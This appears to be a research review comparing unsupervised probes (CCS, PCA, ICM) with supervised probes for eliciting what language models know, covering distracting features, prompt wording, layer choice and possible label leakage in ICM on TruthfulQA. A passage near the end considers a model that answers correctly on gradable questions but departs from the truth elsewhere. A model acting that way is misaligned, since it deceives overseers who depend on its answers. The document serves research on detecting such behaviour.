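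In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues inserted Alice's opinion, again at random. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave her view of the review, and ended with "What do you think? I think it is". The label-free probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the plain T5, but the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similar result with the instruction-trained T5.

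It is less clear that these probes tracked a belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the words "positive" and "negative" matched in two places. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice, which gave the model good reason to predict agreement with her. The experiment shows that a probe can find something other than the review's sentiment, but it is weaker evidence that a model's representation of another person's beliefs displaced its own.

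A subtler version gave Alice a general attitude instead of a stated opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts but did well on the rest. PCA and k-means remained accurate throughout, so the correct choice was still the direction of greatest variation.

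With the plain T5, the label-free probes scored near chance on topic classification, while logistic regression solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model had encoded the answer, but not saliently enough for the label-free methods to find it. However, they report logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, which a probe with thousands of weights may fit well even if the model doesn't encode the answer.

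They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time and have independent errors would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Higher agreement suggests that the two methods find similar directions, despite their different motivations. But it does not show whether those directions represent truth, since two probes that both tracked truth would also tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

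### Prompts change how salient truth is

Changing only the instructions in a prompt can also change what a label-free probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA. The default prompt showed a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt added instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the default prompt than with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the instruction-trained T5, and accuracy on the plain T5 was mostly at chance.

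Laurito and colleagues repeated this test with Mistral-7B. They considered too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so their main results come from CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. Their TruthfulQA results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

| Accuracy on CommonClaim | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA probe | 66% | 79% | 79% |
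| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contained about the same amount of linearly readable information about truth with each one. But PCA gained 13 points from a reminder about myths. The most natural explanation is that the reminder made truth more salient. A researcher without labels could not have measured this gain and would have had to guess which prompt was best.

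If the popular answer to every question in a misconception dataset is false, a label-free probe that detects popular belief gives the opposite answers to a probe that detects truth. Scoring the probe's answers both as given and reversed, then reporting only the higher accuracy, would therefore hide which of the two features it had found.

### Removing the distraction by clustering

Laurito and colleagues accept that salient distractions mislead label-free probes, but argue that better normalization can remove many of these distractions. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the activations of the two halves of each pair and groups the pairs by these averages, using a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups. Within each group, the method adjusts the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately to have a mean of zero and equal spread.

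In the banana example, this would put the banana pairs in one group and the shed pairs in another. Every "positive" text in the banana group has the value 1 along the misleading direction, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero. The same happens in the shed group, which removes the distraction. Sentiment remains because each group contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews. Clustering on each pair's average also helps preserve sentiment, because a feature with opposite values in the two halves of a pair cancels out in the average and cannot determine the groups.

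The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on film reviews. Laurito and colleagues use cluster normalization only in training and apply ordinary normalization to the test data.

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
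| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalization closed 59% of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe when the distraction was a random word, and 72% when it was Alice's opinion. For PCA, it closed 70% with random words but only 6% with Alice's opinion. It usually helped across six models, though less with opinions than with random words. It lowered accuracy on the small model Phi-2. On CommonClaim, it changed scores by at most one point because those prompts contained no separate distraction to remove.

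Laurito and colleagues also found weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues reported. In the test with Alice's dislike of companies, none of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B learned to reproduce her wrong answers, even with ordinary normalization. They suggest that the smaller model did not represent her attitude as saliently as Chinchilla did.

The same test also showed that reading the most salient feature can be better than asking the model, provided that the feature is the intended one. When the examples in the prompt showed Alice avoiding the right answer, Mistral's zero-shot accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%, while the PCA probe scored 100%. The model's outputs followed Alice's example, but the most salient direction in its activations still gave the correct topic.

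Cluster normalization can remove a distraction only if the researcher's clustering picks it up and it varies independently of truth. If the clusters happened to separate questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no", subtracting each cluster's average would remove the truth signal as well. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method cannot distinguish what a model knows from the knowledge it attributes to a simulated character.

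Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana", but they consider a model's representations of other people's beliefs a more lasting problem. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and superstitions helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can obey the same logical rules as the truth. Burns had suggested that only a few features would resemble truth closely, so a researcher could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, though their experiments do not establish how many there are.

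### Harder tests on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to prompting methods, including bootstrapping. They also tested probes trained on labels for an easier task, such as comparing the sizes of two numbers. Most experiments used the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

In the modified GSM8K task, the model sees one correct and one incorrect solution and judges whether the first is more correct. One version of the prompt adds that a professor said the answer is a certain number, taken from one of the two solutions at random. A second version adds exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and a third rewrites one solution in the past or future tense.

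| Added feature | Usual change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Professor's agreement | A fall of more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Changed tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view causes the largest fall in score because it is the most salient of the three. However, the methods' answers still generally tracked correctness. A method that always followed the professor would score 50%, since the professor is right half the time. A method that followed the professor on a third of the problems and scored its usual 80% on the rest would score ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70%. A ten-point fall is therefore compatible with judging most solutions on their merits.

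A professor's opinion is also normally good evidence about a sum, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor guesses at random. A judge who could not check the working could reasonably give the opinion some weight. But elicitation aims to get the model's own judgement, so a method that returns the professor's opinion has failed, even if such opinions are often right outside the experiment.

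Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization with CCS and PCA on the prompts that mention the professor and found no appreciable improvement over ordinary normalization. The method's success with film reviews therefore does not carry over to every task with an inserted opinion.

LIAR is a more natural test because the competing feature is already in the text. It consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels more closely than the correctness labels. The same was true with a prompt about factual correctness, except for ensembles of PCA probes.

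This may be partly because the model did not know whether many of the statements were true. A reader can often infer a speaker's politics from the wording, but checking a claim about a state budget requires specific knowledge. The effects of salience and of the model's ability are therefore hard to separate on LIAR. Even so, a researcher who asked for facts would have received labels that mostly reflected politics, with no sign that this had happened.

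The exception was the ensembles, which used up to 256 principal components instead of only the first. They combined the components' predictions either by adjusting each component to agree with the majority so far or by giving more weight to those that did well on the easier labelled task. The ensembles were less successful on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. The only exception was bootstrapping, which had failed on LIAR. Someone with no labels would not know which of these methods to trust on a new dataset.

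### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Truth can also become less salient when nearly all the training examples have the same label. Subtracting the averages then leaves a weaker truth signal, and should leave none if the training solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100% and measured AUROC on a mixed test set. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every training solution was correct. But when every training solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with balanced data.

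One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, while correct ones look more alike. Subtracting the average would then leave variation between blatant and subtle errors, which a probe could use to recognise correctness in the test set. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the result may be specific to these solutions. Still, the result shows that a label-free probe can work despite imbalance.

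The results were worse on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. Only the probe trained on easier labelled data did better, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of other salient features such as text length.

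A method should also express uncertainty when a claim has no factual answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements and used the larger Llama. Correct solutions should get high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in the middle. The measure of success was

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

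where G and P are the scores on the maths and political items, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. Suppose the maths scores are 4 or −4, equally often, and the political scores are 1 or −1. The relative confidence is then 8/8.5, or 94%. If the political scores are also 4 or −4, it falls to 50%.

No method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. If the two sets of scores had the same mean, a value below 60% would imply that the political scores were spread at least four fifths as widely as the maths scores. CCS failed in a different way. It mainly separated the maths items from the political ones, perhaps because the two datasets were so different.

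Bootstrapping kept the maths and politics on the same scale, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. These labels are not facts, but they follow a consistent pattern, so any method that checks how well labels predict one another would score them as coherent.

### How far the constructed tests apply

Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or fine-tune the model on any method's labels. ICM might do better, but in the professor experiment its score might favour labels that always agree with the professor over correct ones. Labels that agree with the professor follow a simple pattern that a model could predict almost perfectly from examples, while correctness is harder for the model to judge. They would also satisfy the rule that two solutions with different answers cannot both be correct.

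Defenders of label-free methods can reply that researchers built these datasets to make the methods fail. Real datasets do not have "Banana" added to half of their examples, and Canavan and colleagues concede that some of their tests are unrealistic, including the mixture of maths and politics. Less salient additions, such as a change of tense, did little harm. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments how often a label-free method would fail in ordinary use.

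Even if the reply is right, a constructed counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that these methods find truth because truth is logically consistent. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem also does not depend on how realistic any dataset is. And the reply does not apply to LIAR and Civil Comments, where the competing features occur naturally. Researchers noticed these failures because they had gold labels for both features, which they would not have on questions that nobody can grade.

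TruthfulQA includes popular misconceptions by design, so a label-free method could find popular belief instead of truth. ICM's 90.9% with the larger Llama shows that this did not happen there, but the prompts did not include a character who endorsed the misconceptions. Adding one to a random half of the claims and rerunning ICM would test whether its success depends on truth being the most salient pattern.

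## How far unsupervised probes fall short of supervised ones

If truth is the most prominent feature in a model's activations, a probe trained without labels should do almost as well as one trained with them. Published comparisons put the gap anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Part of this spread comes from differences in datasets and prompts, and the rest from studies using different supervised baselines.

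### CCS and ICM on the same benchmarks

Wen and colleagues trained CCS probes on the benchmarks they had used for ICM, using Burns and colleagues' settings. CCS scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 90.9% for ICM; 67.0% on GSM8K-verification, compared with 77.0%; and 53.0% on Alpaca, compared with 68.0%. CCS accuracy varied significantly from layer to layer. Its scores here are for the best layer and the better of the two ways to assign true and false to the probe's outputs, which can only favour CCS.

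The two scores are still not directly comparable, because ICM's 90.9% comes from fine-tuning the model on its labels, while CCS leaves the model unchanged. The gap therefore reflects both the quality of the labels and the effect of fine-tuning. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on CCS's labels or fit a probe to ICM's. On TruthfulQA, ICM also had help from a consistency rule built on the gold labels.

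On GSM8K, fine-tuning could account for all of ICM's lead of about ten points over CCS. CCS scored within about a point of the 68% that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got by putting correct labels in the prompt. Neither method changes the model. Fine-tuning on gold labels scored about ten points higher than prompting with them. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used slightly different prompts and test sets.

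The TruthfulQA gap is harder to explain by fine-tuning. Adding four examples with random labels to the prompt raised the 70B model's accuracy there by about 13 points over zero-shot prompting. If the zero-shot score was near 60%, the new score was about 73%, ten points above CCS, without fine-tuning or correct labels. The unchanged model's outputs could therefore contain information that CCS did not find in its activations. The examples may account for the difference, since CCS is normally run on prompts without any. Running CCS on prompts with a few randomly labelled examples would test this.

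It is unclear whether CCS's 63% on TruthfulQA beats a random probe. Random directions averaged 63.9% on Fry and colleagues' datasets, but Wen and colleagues give no score for a random probe on TruthfulQA. They give none for a supervised probe either, so 63% could also be close to the best that any linear probe could do on those activations.

### Studies that supply the missing scores

Other researchers have measured supervised probes on TruthfulQA. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for directions along which they could shift a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used only supervised probes to test whether a single boundary separates true from false across many tasks.

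Two studies scored label-free and supervised probes side by side. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) trained probes and fine-tuned models to pick the response that better follows an instruction, and tested them on different kinds of data, including TruthfulQA. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Quirky Models, which answer truthfully for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob".

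A dash in the table means the study reports no such score. Wen and colleagues do not name the models for their CCS runs, so the table lists the models they used for ICM, on the assumption that these were the same.

| Study and model | Data and measure | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe | What labels chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA, accuracy | 63.0% | – | – | Layer and sign |
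| Wen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K-verification, accuracy | 67.0% | – | – | Layer and sign |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B chat | TruthfulQA, accuracy | – | – | 82.3% | Attention heads |
| Clymer and colleagues, LLaMA 30B | 15 instruction-following datasets, accuracy | 53% | – | 86% | Not stated for CCS |
| Clymer and colleagues, LLaMA 30B | TruthfulQA after training on other data, accuracy | about 64% | – | about 55% | Not stated for CCS |
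| Mallen and colleagues, eight models | Bob's questions after training on Alice's, gap recovered | 66% | 66% | 89% | Layer and sign |
| Mallen and colleagues, eight models | Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones, gap recovered | 54% | 54% | 75% | Layer and sign |

You cannot always tell from a method's name whether it uses labels. Liu and colleagues list Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2023, among the unsupervised probes. But Clymer and colleagues computed their LAT direction by subtracting the average activations for bad responses from those for good ones, which requires labels. They also tested a version of Li and colleagues' method that works the same way. Marks and Tegmark used a similar probe in 2023 on single-sentence true and false statements, and Liu and colleagues class it as supervised. A TruthfulQA score for LAT is therefore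 label-free only if the direction was chosen without labels.

### The supervised ceiling on TruthfulQA

Supervised probes do well on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues got 82.3% from logistic regression and 77.1% from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, where chance is 50%. Li and colleagues report more than 83%, and contrast this with the 30% accuracy of the model's zero-shot answers. The 83% and 30% are not directly comparable, because a probe only has to classify given answers as true or false, while the model has to write a true one.

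Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole Llama 2 model on the same TruthfulQA data. It scored 79.5%, slightly below logistic regression, so the restriction to a linear boundary did not lower the probe's score on this benchmark. CCS scored about 19 points below the logistic regression probe, even though it was used on a model with ten times as many parameters. This suggests that TruthfulQA's labels can be read from activations and that CCS usually finds some other direction.

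But the two scores come from different setups. Liu and colleagues used a chat model, while Wen and colleagues used base models. Liu and colleagues also probed attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads, picked the most accurate ones using labelled validation data, and combined them. In their tests across tasks, probes on attention heads beat probes on whole-layer activations by at least three points. CCS used one layer at a time, so some of the 19-point gap may come from the difference in which activations were probed.

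Clymer and colleagues provide a second CCS result on TruthfulQA, though they report it on an unusual scale called differential elicitation:

DE = (S − Z) / T

Here S is the method's accuracy on the target data, Z is the accuracy of a zero-shot baseline, and T is the accuracy after training on labelled target data with the best available method. For TruthfulQA, Z was 40.7% and T was 93.9%. CCS, trained on general instructions and exam questions, had a DE of 0.25, so its accuracy was 40.7% + 0.25 × 93.9%, or about 64%. Fine-tuning on the same data with labels had the same DE. The supervised probe's DE of 0.15 corresponds to an accuracy of about 55%, and the random baseline's 0.11 to about 51%.

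The zero-shot baseline did worse than chance because it picked the response the model found more probable, which on TruthfulQA is often the misconception. DE therefore makes weak methods look better than they are, since even random choices earn a positive score. Converting to accuracy removes that effect, and CCS still scores 13 points above random choices, but 30 points below a model trained on labelled TruthfulQA pairs.

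CCS scored 63% and 64% on TruthfulQA in the two studies, which used different models, item formats and training data, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Both scores are well below the 82% or more that supervised probes reach when they train on the benchmark itself.

### Where the information is present and CCS misses it

A low CCS score could mean that the contrast pairs contain little information about the right answer. Clymer and colleagues tested a supervised method that helps to rule this out for their data. They showed the model a response followed by the question whether the responder successfully follows the instruction, and completed the text once with "Yes" and once with "No". CCS searched these pairs without labels. The supervised method, contrastive representation arithmetic, used the labels to average over pairs of good and bad responses:

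direction = average of [φ(good, Yes) − φ(good, No)] − [φ(bad, Yes) − φ(bad, No)]

The first bracket contains the difference between "Yes" and "No" plus the difference between a true and a false completion. The second contains the same difference between "Yes" and "No", but "No" is now the true completion. Subtracting the second bracket from the first cancels the effect of the words and doubles the effect of truth.

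When the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of data, the supervised method averaged 85% and CCS averaged 53%. Chance is 50%, so CCS gained 3 points over chance from the same prompts that gave the supervised method 35. The comparison isn't perfect, because the supervised method also used labels to pick the 48 most predictive attention heads. The researchers stored the model's parameters at reduced precision, which they estimate lowers accuracy by around 5%, but they did this for every method. Their CCS probes also had to detect whether a response followed an instruction, which overlaps with whether it is true but isn't the same.

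The transfer results don't make a strong case for CCS. On datasets built only to make the test data very different from the training data, CCS had an average DE of −0.20, close to the random baseline's −0.24, while the best supervised probe had 0.07. On datasets designed to expose specific failures, CCS had the highest average, 0.16, but random choices scored 0.08 because the zero-shot baseline was so often wrong.

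### Datasets where the gap nearly closes

Shrivastava and colleagues got much better results on a few datasets. Their ICM-inspired probe, which searches for labels that a linear probe can predict from one another, did about as well as CCS and was "often very close to the supervised ceiling".

They attribute this to the margin, the distance between the examples and the boundary that separates the two classes. Suppose that under one labelling, a probe trained on some examples gives the others scores of 3 and −3, on the correct sides of the boundary. Under a second labelling, the scores are only 0.5 and −0.5. A logistic probe assigns the expected labels a probability of about 0.95 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. The average log probabilities are −0.05 and −0.47, so the search ranks the first labelling higher.

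The confidence loss of CCS leads to the same choice. If the two halves of each pair have opposite scores, the smaller of their probabilities is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, which gives losses of 0.002 and 0.14. Both methods therefore favor a direction that splits the examples into two widely separated groups, and they find truth whenever it produces the widest split.

This also means that mutual predictability is less useful in a probe than in ICM. A language model predicting labels from a prompt can use what it learned about the words "True" and "truthfulness", but a probe only has the positions of the activations. It therefore cannot distinguish a split between true and false claims from an equally wide split between two topics, which may be why an earlier version of the ICM-inspired probe failed on news topics.

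Shrivastava and colleagues were surprised that maximising a margin works so well, and they note that the datasets were not stress tests. They do not describe the result as specific to misconceptions. Burns and colleagues also originally tested CCS on ordinary tasks, where it scored on average 12.5 points below supervised probes. So even on easy data, the gap may depend on the choice of tasks and models.

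### How the gap varies from dataset to dataset

Mallen and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, because they trained the label-free and supervised probes on the same contrast pairs. They fine-tuned eight models on 12 datasets, giving each model one set of correct answers and one set of plausible errors. In the addition errors, the first digit of the sum is raised by one. The errors about whether one statement contradicts another come from only looking for words such as "not" and "never".

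In their hardest test, Mallen and colleagues train a probe on Alice's easiest questions and test it on Bob's hardest. They measure how much of the AUROC gap between a floor and a ceiling each method recovers. The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which scores 0.53 against the truth, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions, which scores 0.87. CCS and the PCA probe both recover 54% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.71. Logistic regression on the contrast pairs recovers 75%, for an AUROC of 0.79. The order sometimes changes on individual datasets.

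| Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 93% | 82% | 92% |
| Addition | 73% | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | 59% | 63% | 49% |
| Multiplication | 72% | 73% | 88% |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 52% | 38% | 92% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 35% | 37% | 86% |

CCS matches the supervised probe on sentiment, and the PCA probe beats the supervised probe on addition and subtraction. Both label-free probes fall far behind on hemispheres and contradictions. Whether labels appear necessary therefore depends on which dataset is tested. The supervised probe's lead on hemispheres and contradictions shows that the contrast pairs contained the information needed to classify them.

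Of the 12 datasets, the one that most closely resembles a common misconception asks whether a city is the capital of its region, and Bob answers as if the capital were always the largest city. The floor and ceiling AUROCs are 0.89 and 0.93, so small differences in AUROC become huge percentages of the gap recovered. CCS recovers −668% and the supervised probe −103%, which correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.6 and 0.85. Rounding in the published figures makes the CCS estimate uncertain by several hundredths, but the supervised probe is clearly better on this one dataset.

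### How the prompt changes the gap

The results above come from prompts with one fixed wording per dataset. With Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues also tried a random mixture of ten or more wordings, and a standardised version that put these varied texts into a common frame ending in the question "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Gap recovered with Mistral 7B | Single wording | Mixture | Standardised |
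|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| PCA probe | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| Supervised probe | 87% | 83% | 65% |

The PCA probe scored within 1 point of the supervised probe with the common frame. With the mixture, the supervised probe's performance barely dropped, but both label-free probes lost nearly all of theirs, and the gap between the PCA and supervised probes grew to 77 points. Wording alone caused this change, since the model, datasets and questions were the same throughout.

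A likely reason is that the mixture makes contrast pairs differ from one another in ways unrelated to truth. If each wording changes how the model represents the final answer, these changes can account for more of the variation than truth does. A supervised probe can ignore these changes because its labels do not depend on the wording. The common frame ends every text the same way and includes an explicit question about factual correctness, which probably makes the final activations more alike and truth more prominent.

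The gap can narrow because the supervised probe gets worse, so a small gap is not always a good sign for the unsupervised one. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, the common frame closed the gap partly by lowering the supervised probe's score from 87% to 65%. In Laurito and colleagues' test on CommonClaim, by contrast, a reminder about myths closed most of the gap, and did so only by improving the PCA probe.

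### How the layer changes the gap

In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, the earliest layers contain little information about the answer. Probes on the middle layers usually recover the model's knowledge, whichever name is in the prompt. On later layers, supervised probes trained on prompts with the name Alice sometimes match the model's wrong output on prompts with the name Bob, so a probe can score very well in training and still reproduce the model's errors.

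Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training distribution is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. If no layer qualifies, they choose the middle one. They use labelled examples from the training distribution to apply this rule and to determine the probe's sign.

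This relies less on labels than the CCS runs of Wen and colleagues, who picked the layer with the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself. Their score of 63.0% on TruthfulQA is therefore the most CCS would have scored there with any layer, and a rule that used no labels could easily have picked a worse one. A developer could label some easy questions and use them to choose a layer, but could not do so with questions that nobody can grade.

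### Which supervised probe is the right comparison

A supervised probe trained on the target questions is a useful ceiling, but it requires correct labels for those questions, and anyone who has those labels doesn't need to elicit them. When people can't grade the target questions, the realistic alternative to an unsupervised probe is a supervised probe trained on other questions that they can grade.

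The supervised probes that score well on TruthfulQA do much worse on other datasets. When Liu and colleagues applied the logistic regression probe that scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA to eight other datasets, its average accuracy fell to 54.4%. The difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%, which is hardly better than guessing. Prompting the model to judge the answers scored about 63% on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets. The probes had evidently learned many patterns specific to TruthfulQA, perhaps including the way its true and false answers are written. Part of the 19-point gap between supervised probes and CCS on TruthfulQA may therefore come from these patterns.

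Training on more varied data made supervised probes more general. Liu and colleagues trained them on 41 datasets and tested them on kinds of tasks absent from training. Logistic regression averaged 69.2% and the difference of means 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for prompting the model to judge. Variety mattered more than quantity, since ten examples from each dataset (about 410 labels) did about as well as 800 from each. This weakens the practical case for label-free probes, because a few hundred labels on simple, varied questions are easy to collect. But Liu and colleagues did not run CCS or PCA on these tasks, so a label-free probe might still do as well.

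Mallen and colleagues made that comparison, and the supervised probe did better on average, even though it was trained only on Alice's easy questions. They also tested the main advantage that label-free probes should have, the ability to train on the questions of interest. When CCS and PCA trained on all the examples, with both names and every level of difficulty, their recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to set the sign. They conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

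Salience may help explain the drop. In Alice's contexts, the true answer matches the answer the model is about to give. In Bob's contexts, the two can differ, but both flip under negation, so a label-free probe trained on data that includes Bob's contexts may find a mixture of them. Training on the questions of interest therefore exposes the probe to a distraction, the model's upcoming answer. The common frame reduced this problem for the PCA probe with Mistral 7B. After training on all the data, that probe recovered 67%, slightly more than the supervised probe.

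One result favours the label-free probes. CCS and PCA probes trained on Alice's easy questions rarely switched to the model's wrong answers when tested with Bob, and their accuracy on easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well. Supervised probes were more accurate on average, but two that did equally well on easy questions could behave quite differently on the hard ones. A developer who can't check the hard questions might accept some loss of accuracy for that predictability. Mallen and colleagues suggest combining accuracy and predictability by building the label-free probes' tendency into a supervised probe.

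All of this assumes that the model is truthful on the questions people can grade. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use a process that gives correct answers on gradable questions and departs from the truth only on the others. Researchers could not use labels on the gradable questions to distinguish that process from real knowledge of the truth. A label-free method would be most valuable in this situation, but none of these experiments tested the probes in it.

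### An experiment that could settle the TruthfulQA gap

Wen and colleagues report that CCS scores 63.0% on TruthfulQA, which has two possible explanations. A single layer of the base model may hold little linear information about these labels, or it may hold that information while CCS picks up something else. A supervised probe on the same contrast pairs would distinguish them. Suppose a random probe scores 58%. If the supervised probe scores 66%, CCS has gained five of the eight available points, and most of ICM's lead must come from another source, such as fine-tuning or the consistency rule. If the supervised probe scores 85%, CCS has gained only five of 27 available points.

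The test would need to compare random, PCA, CCS, ICM-inspired and supervised probes on identical activations, using several prompts, one of which contains randomly labelled examples. All answers to a question should be kept together in either the training or the test data, because a supervised probe could otherwise learn from one answer how to mark another. The layer should be chosen without TruthfulQA labels, for example by accuracy on a separate set of easy facts. Testing the supervised probe on a second set of misconceptions would show how much of its score is specific to TruthfulQA.

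Fine-tuning the model on each probe's labels would then allow a direct comparison with ICM and gold labels. Probing takes little compute, since each of the 3,560 claims needs one pass through the model with "True" and one with "False", or 7,120 short texts per prompt.

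## Whether a high TruthfulQA score shows knowledge of the truth

The claim that label-free methods can separate truth from popular belief rests largely on ICM's score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA. A model could reach that score without a general ability to recognise truth. The benchmark's own labels or differences in style between true and false answers may have helped the model, or it may have memorised the answer key or read articles that debunk the myths in the benchmark.

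### Gold labels in the consistency rule

Wen and colleagues describe ICM's rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true", but a question in the benchmark can have several true answers. In *truthful qa formatted*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, three of the six answers to a question about rainfall in Seattle are labeled true. A search that followed the rule would have to label at least two of those False.

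Shrivastava and colleagues describe a different rule, in which two answers to the same question must get the same predicted label if their gold labels match and opposite labels if they don't. This account is credible, partly because Fabien Roger worked on both studies. Wen and colleagues mention only the stated rule in their published descriptions.

The rule based on gold labels reveals much more about the correct answers than the stated rule does. Another question in the Hugging Face copy, about what happens if you wear a tin-foil hat, has one true answer and six false ones. The stated rule allows eight labellings, because any one of the seven answers could be true, or none of them. The rule based on gold labels allows only two, the correct labelling and its reverse. Across the whole dataset, it reduces the number of possible labellings from 2³⁵⁶⁰ to at most 2⁸¹⁷, or one two-way choice per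 question. ICM still has to work out which group of answers is true, but it doesn't have to work out which answers belong together.

Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. Four of the claims name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four are false. The model should easily reject the first three because those cities are capitals. Saint Petersburg is harder because it is very large and isn't a capital, so the model might mark that claim True if it judged the claim separately from the others.

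Suppose ICM has marked the London claim False and then marks the Saint Petersburg claim True. These labels break the rule, so ICM compares marking both True with marking both False. The model assigns a very low probability to the London claim being true, so ICM marks both False. One obvious error can determine the labels of all four claims in this way, and the Saint Petersburg label is correct even if the model cannot answer the question.

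The method may find the correct labels even if the model has not learned that London is a capital. Only one city can be the biggest, so a prompt that marks all four claims True contradicts itself, which may lower its mutual predictability. Under the stated rule, ruling out "all True" would still leave five possibilities, because either one of the four cities is the right answer or none is. Under the rule based on gold labels, the only alternative is "all False", which is correct.

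A simple calculation shows how large the effect on the training labels could be. Suppose the model judges single claims with 73% accuracy, roughly what it achieves with four randomly labelled examples in the prompt, and the search in effect takes a majority vote among the answers to each question. If the errors were independent, accuracy would rise to about 82% with four answers per question and 87% with five. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model that has learned a myth will tend to misjudge several answers to the same question.

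### How much of the score the leak could explain

The rule applies only to the training data, so the leak can raise the test score by improving ICM's labels, but it does not directly correct the test answers.

The best evidence against leakage as the main explanation is an experiment in which Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, and with it the gold labels it contains. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, so it seems that most of the gain does not depend on those labels. But "moderately" could still mean several points, and ICM's lead over simpler methods is not much larger than that.

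When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a model on predictions from prompts with randomly labelled examples, without any consistency rule, it recovered at least 62% of the gap on every dataset. If the gap on TruthfulQA runs from 60% to 92%, as Wen and colleagues found, that corresponds to an accuracy of at least 80%. The consistency rule, bootstrapping and the rest of ICM would then account for at most the remaining 11 points. This estimate is rough because the two studies used slightly different prompts.

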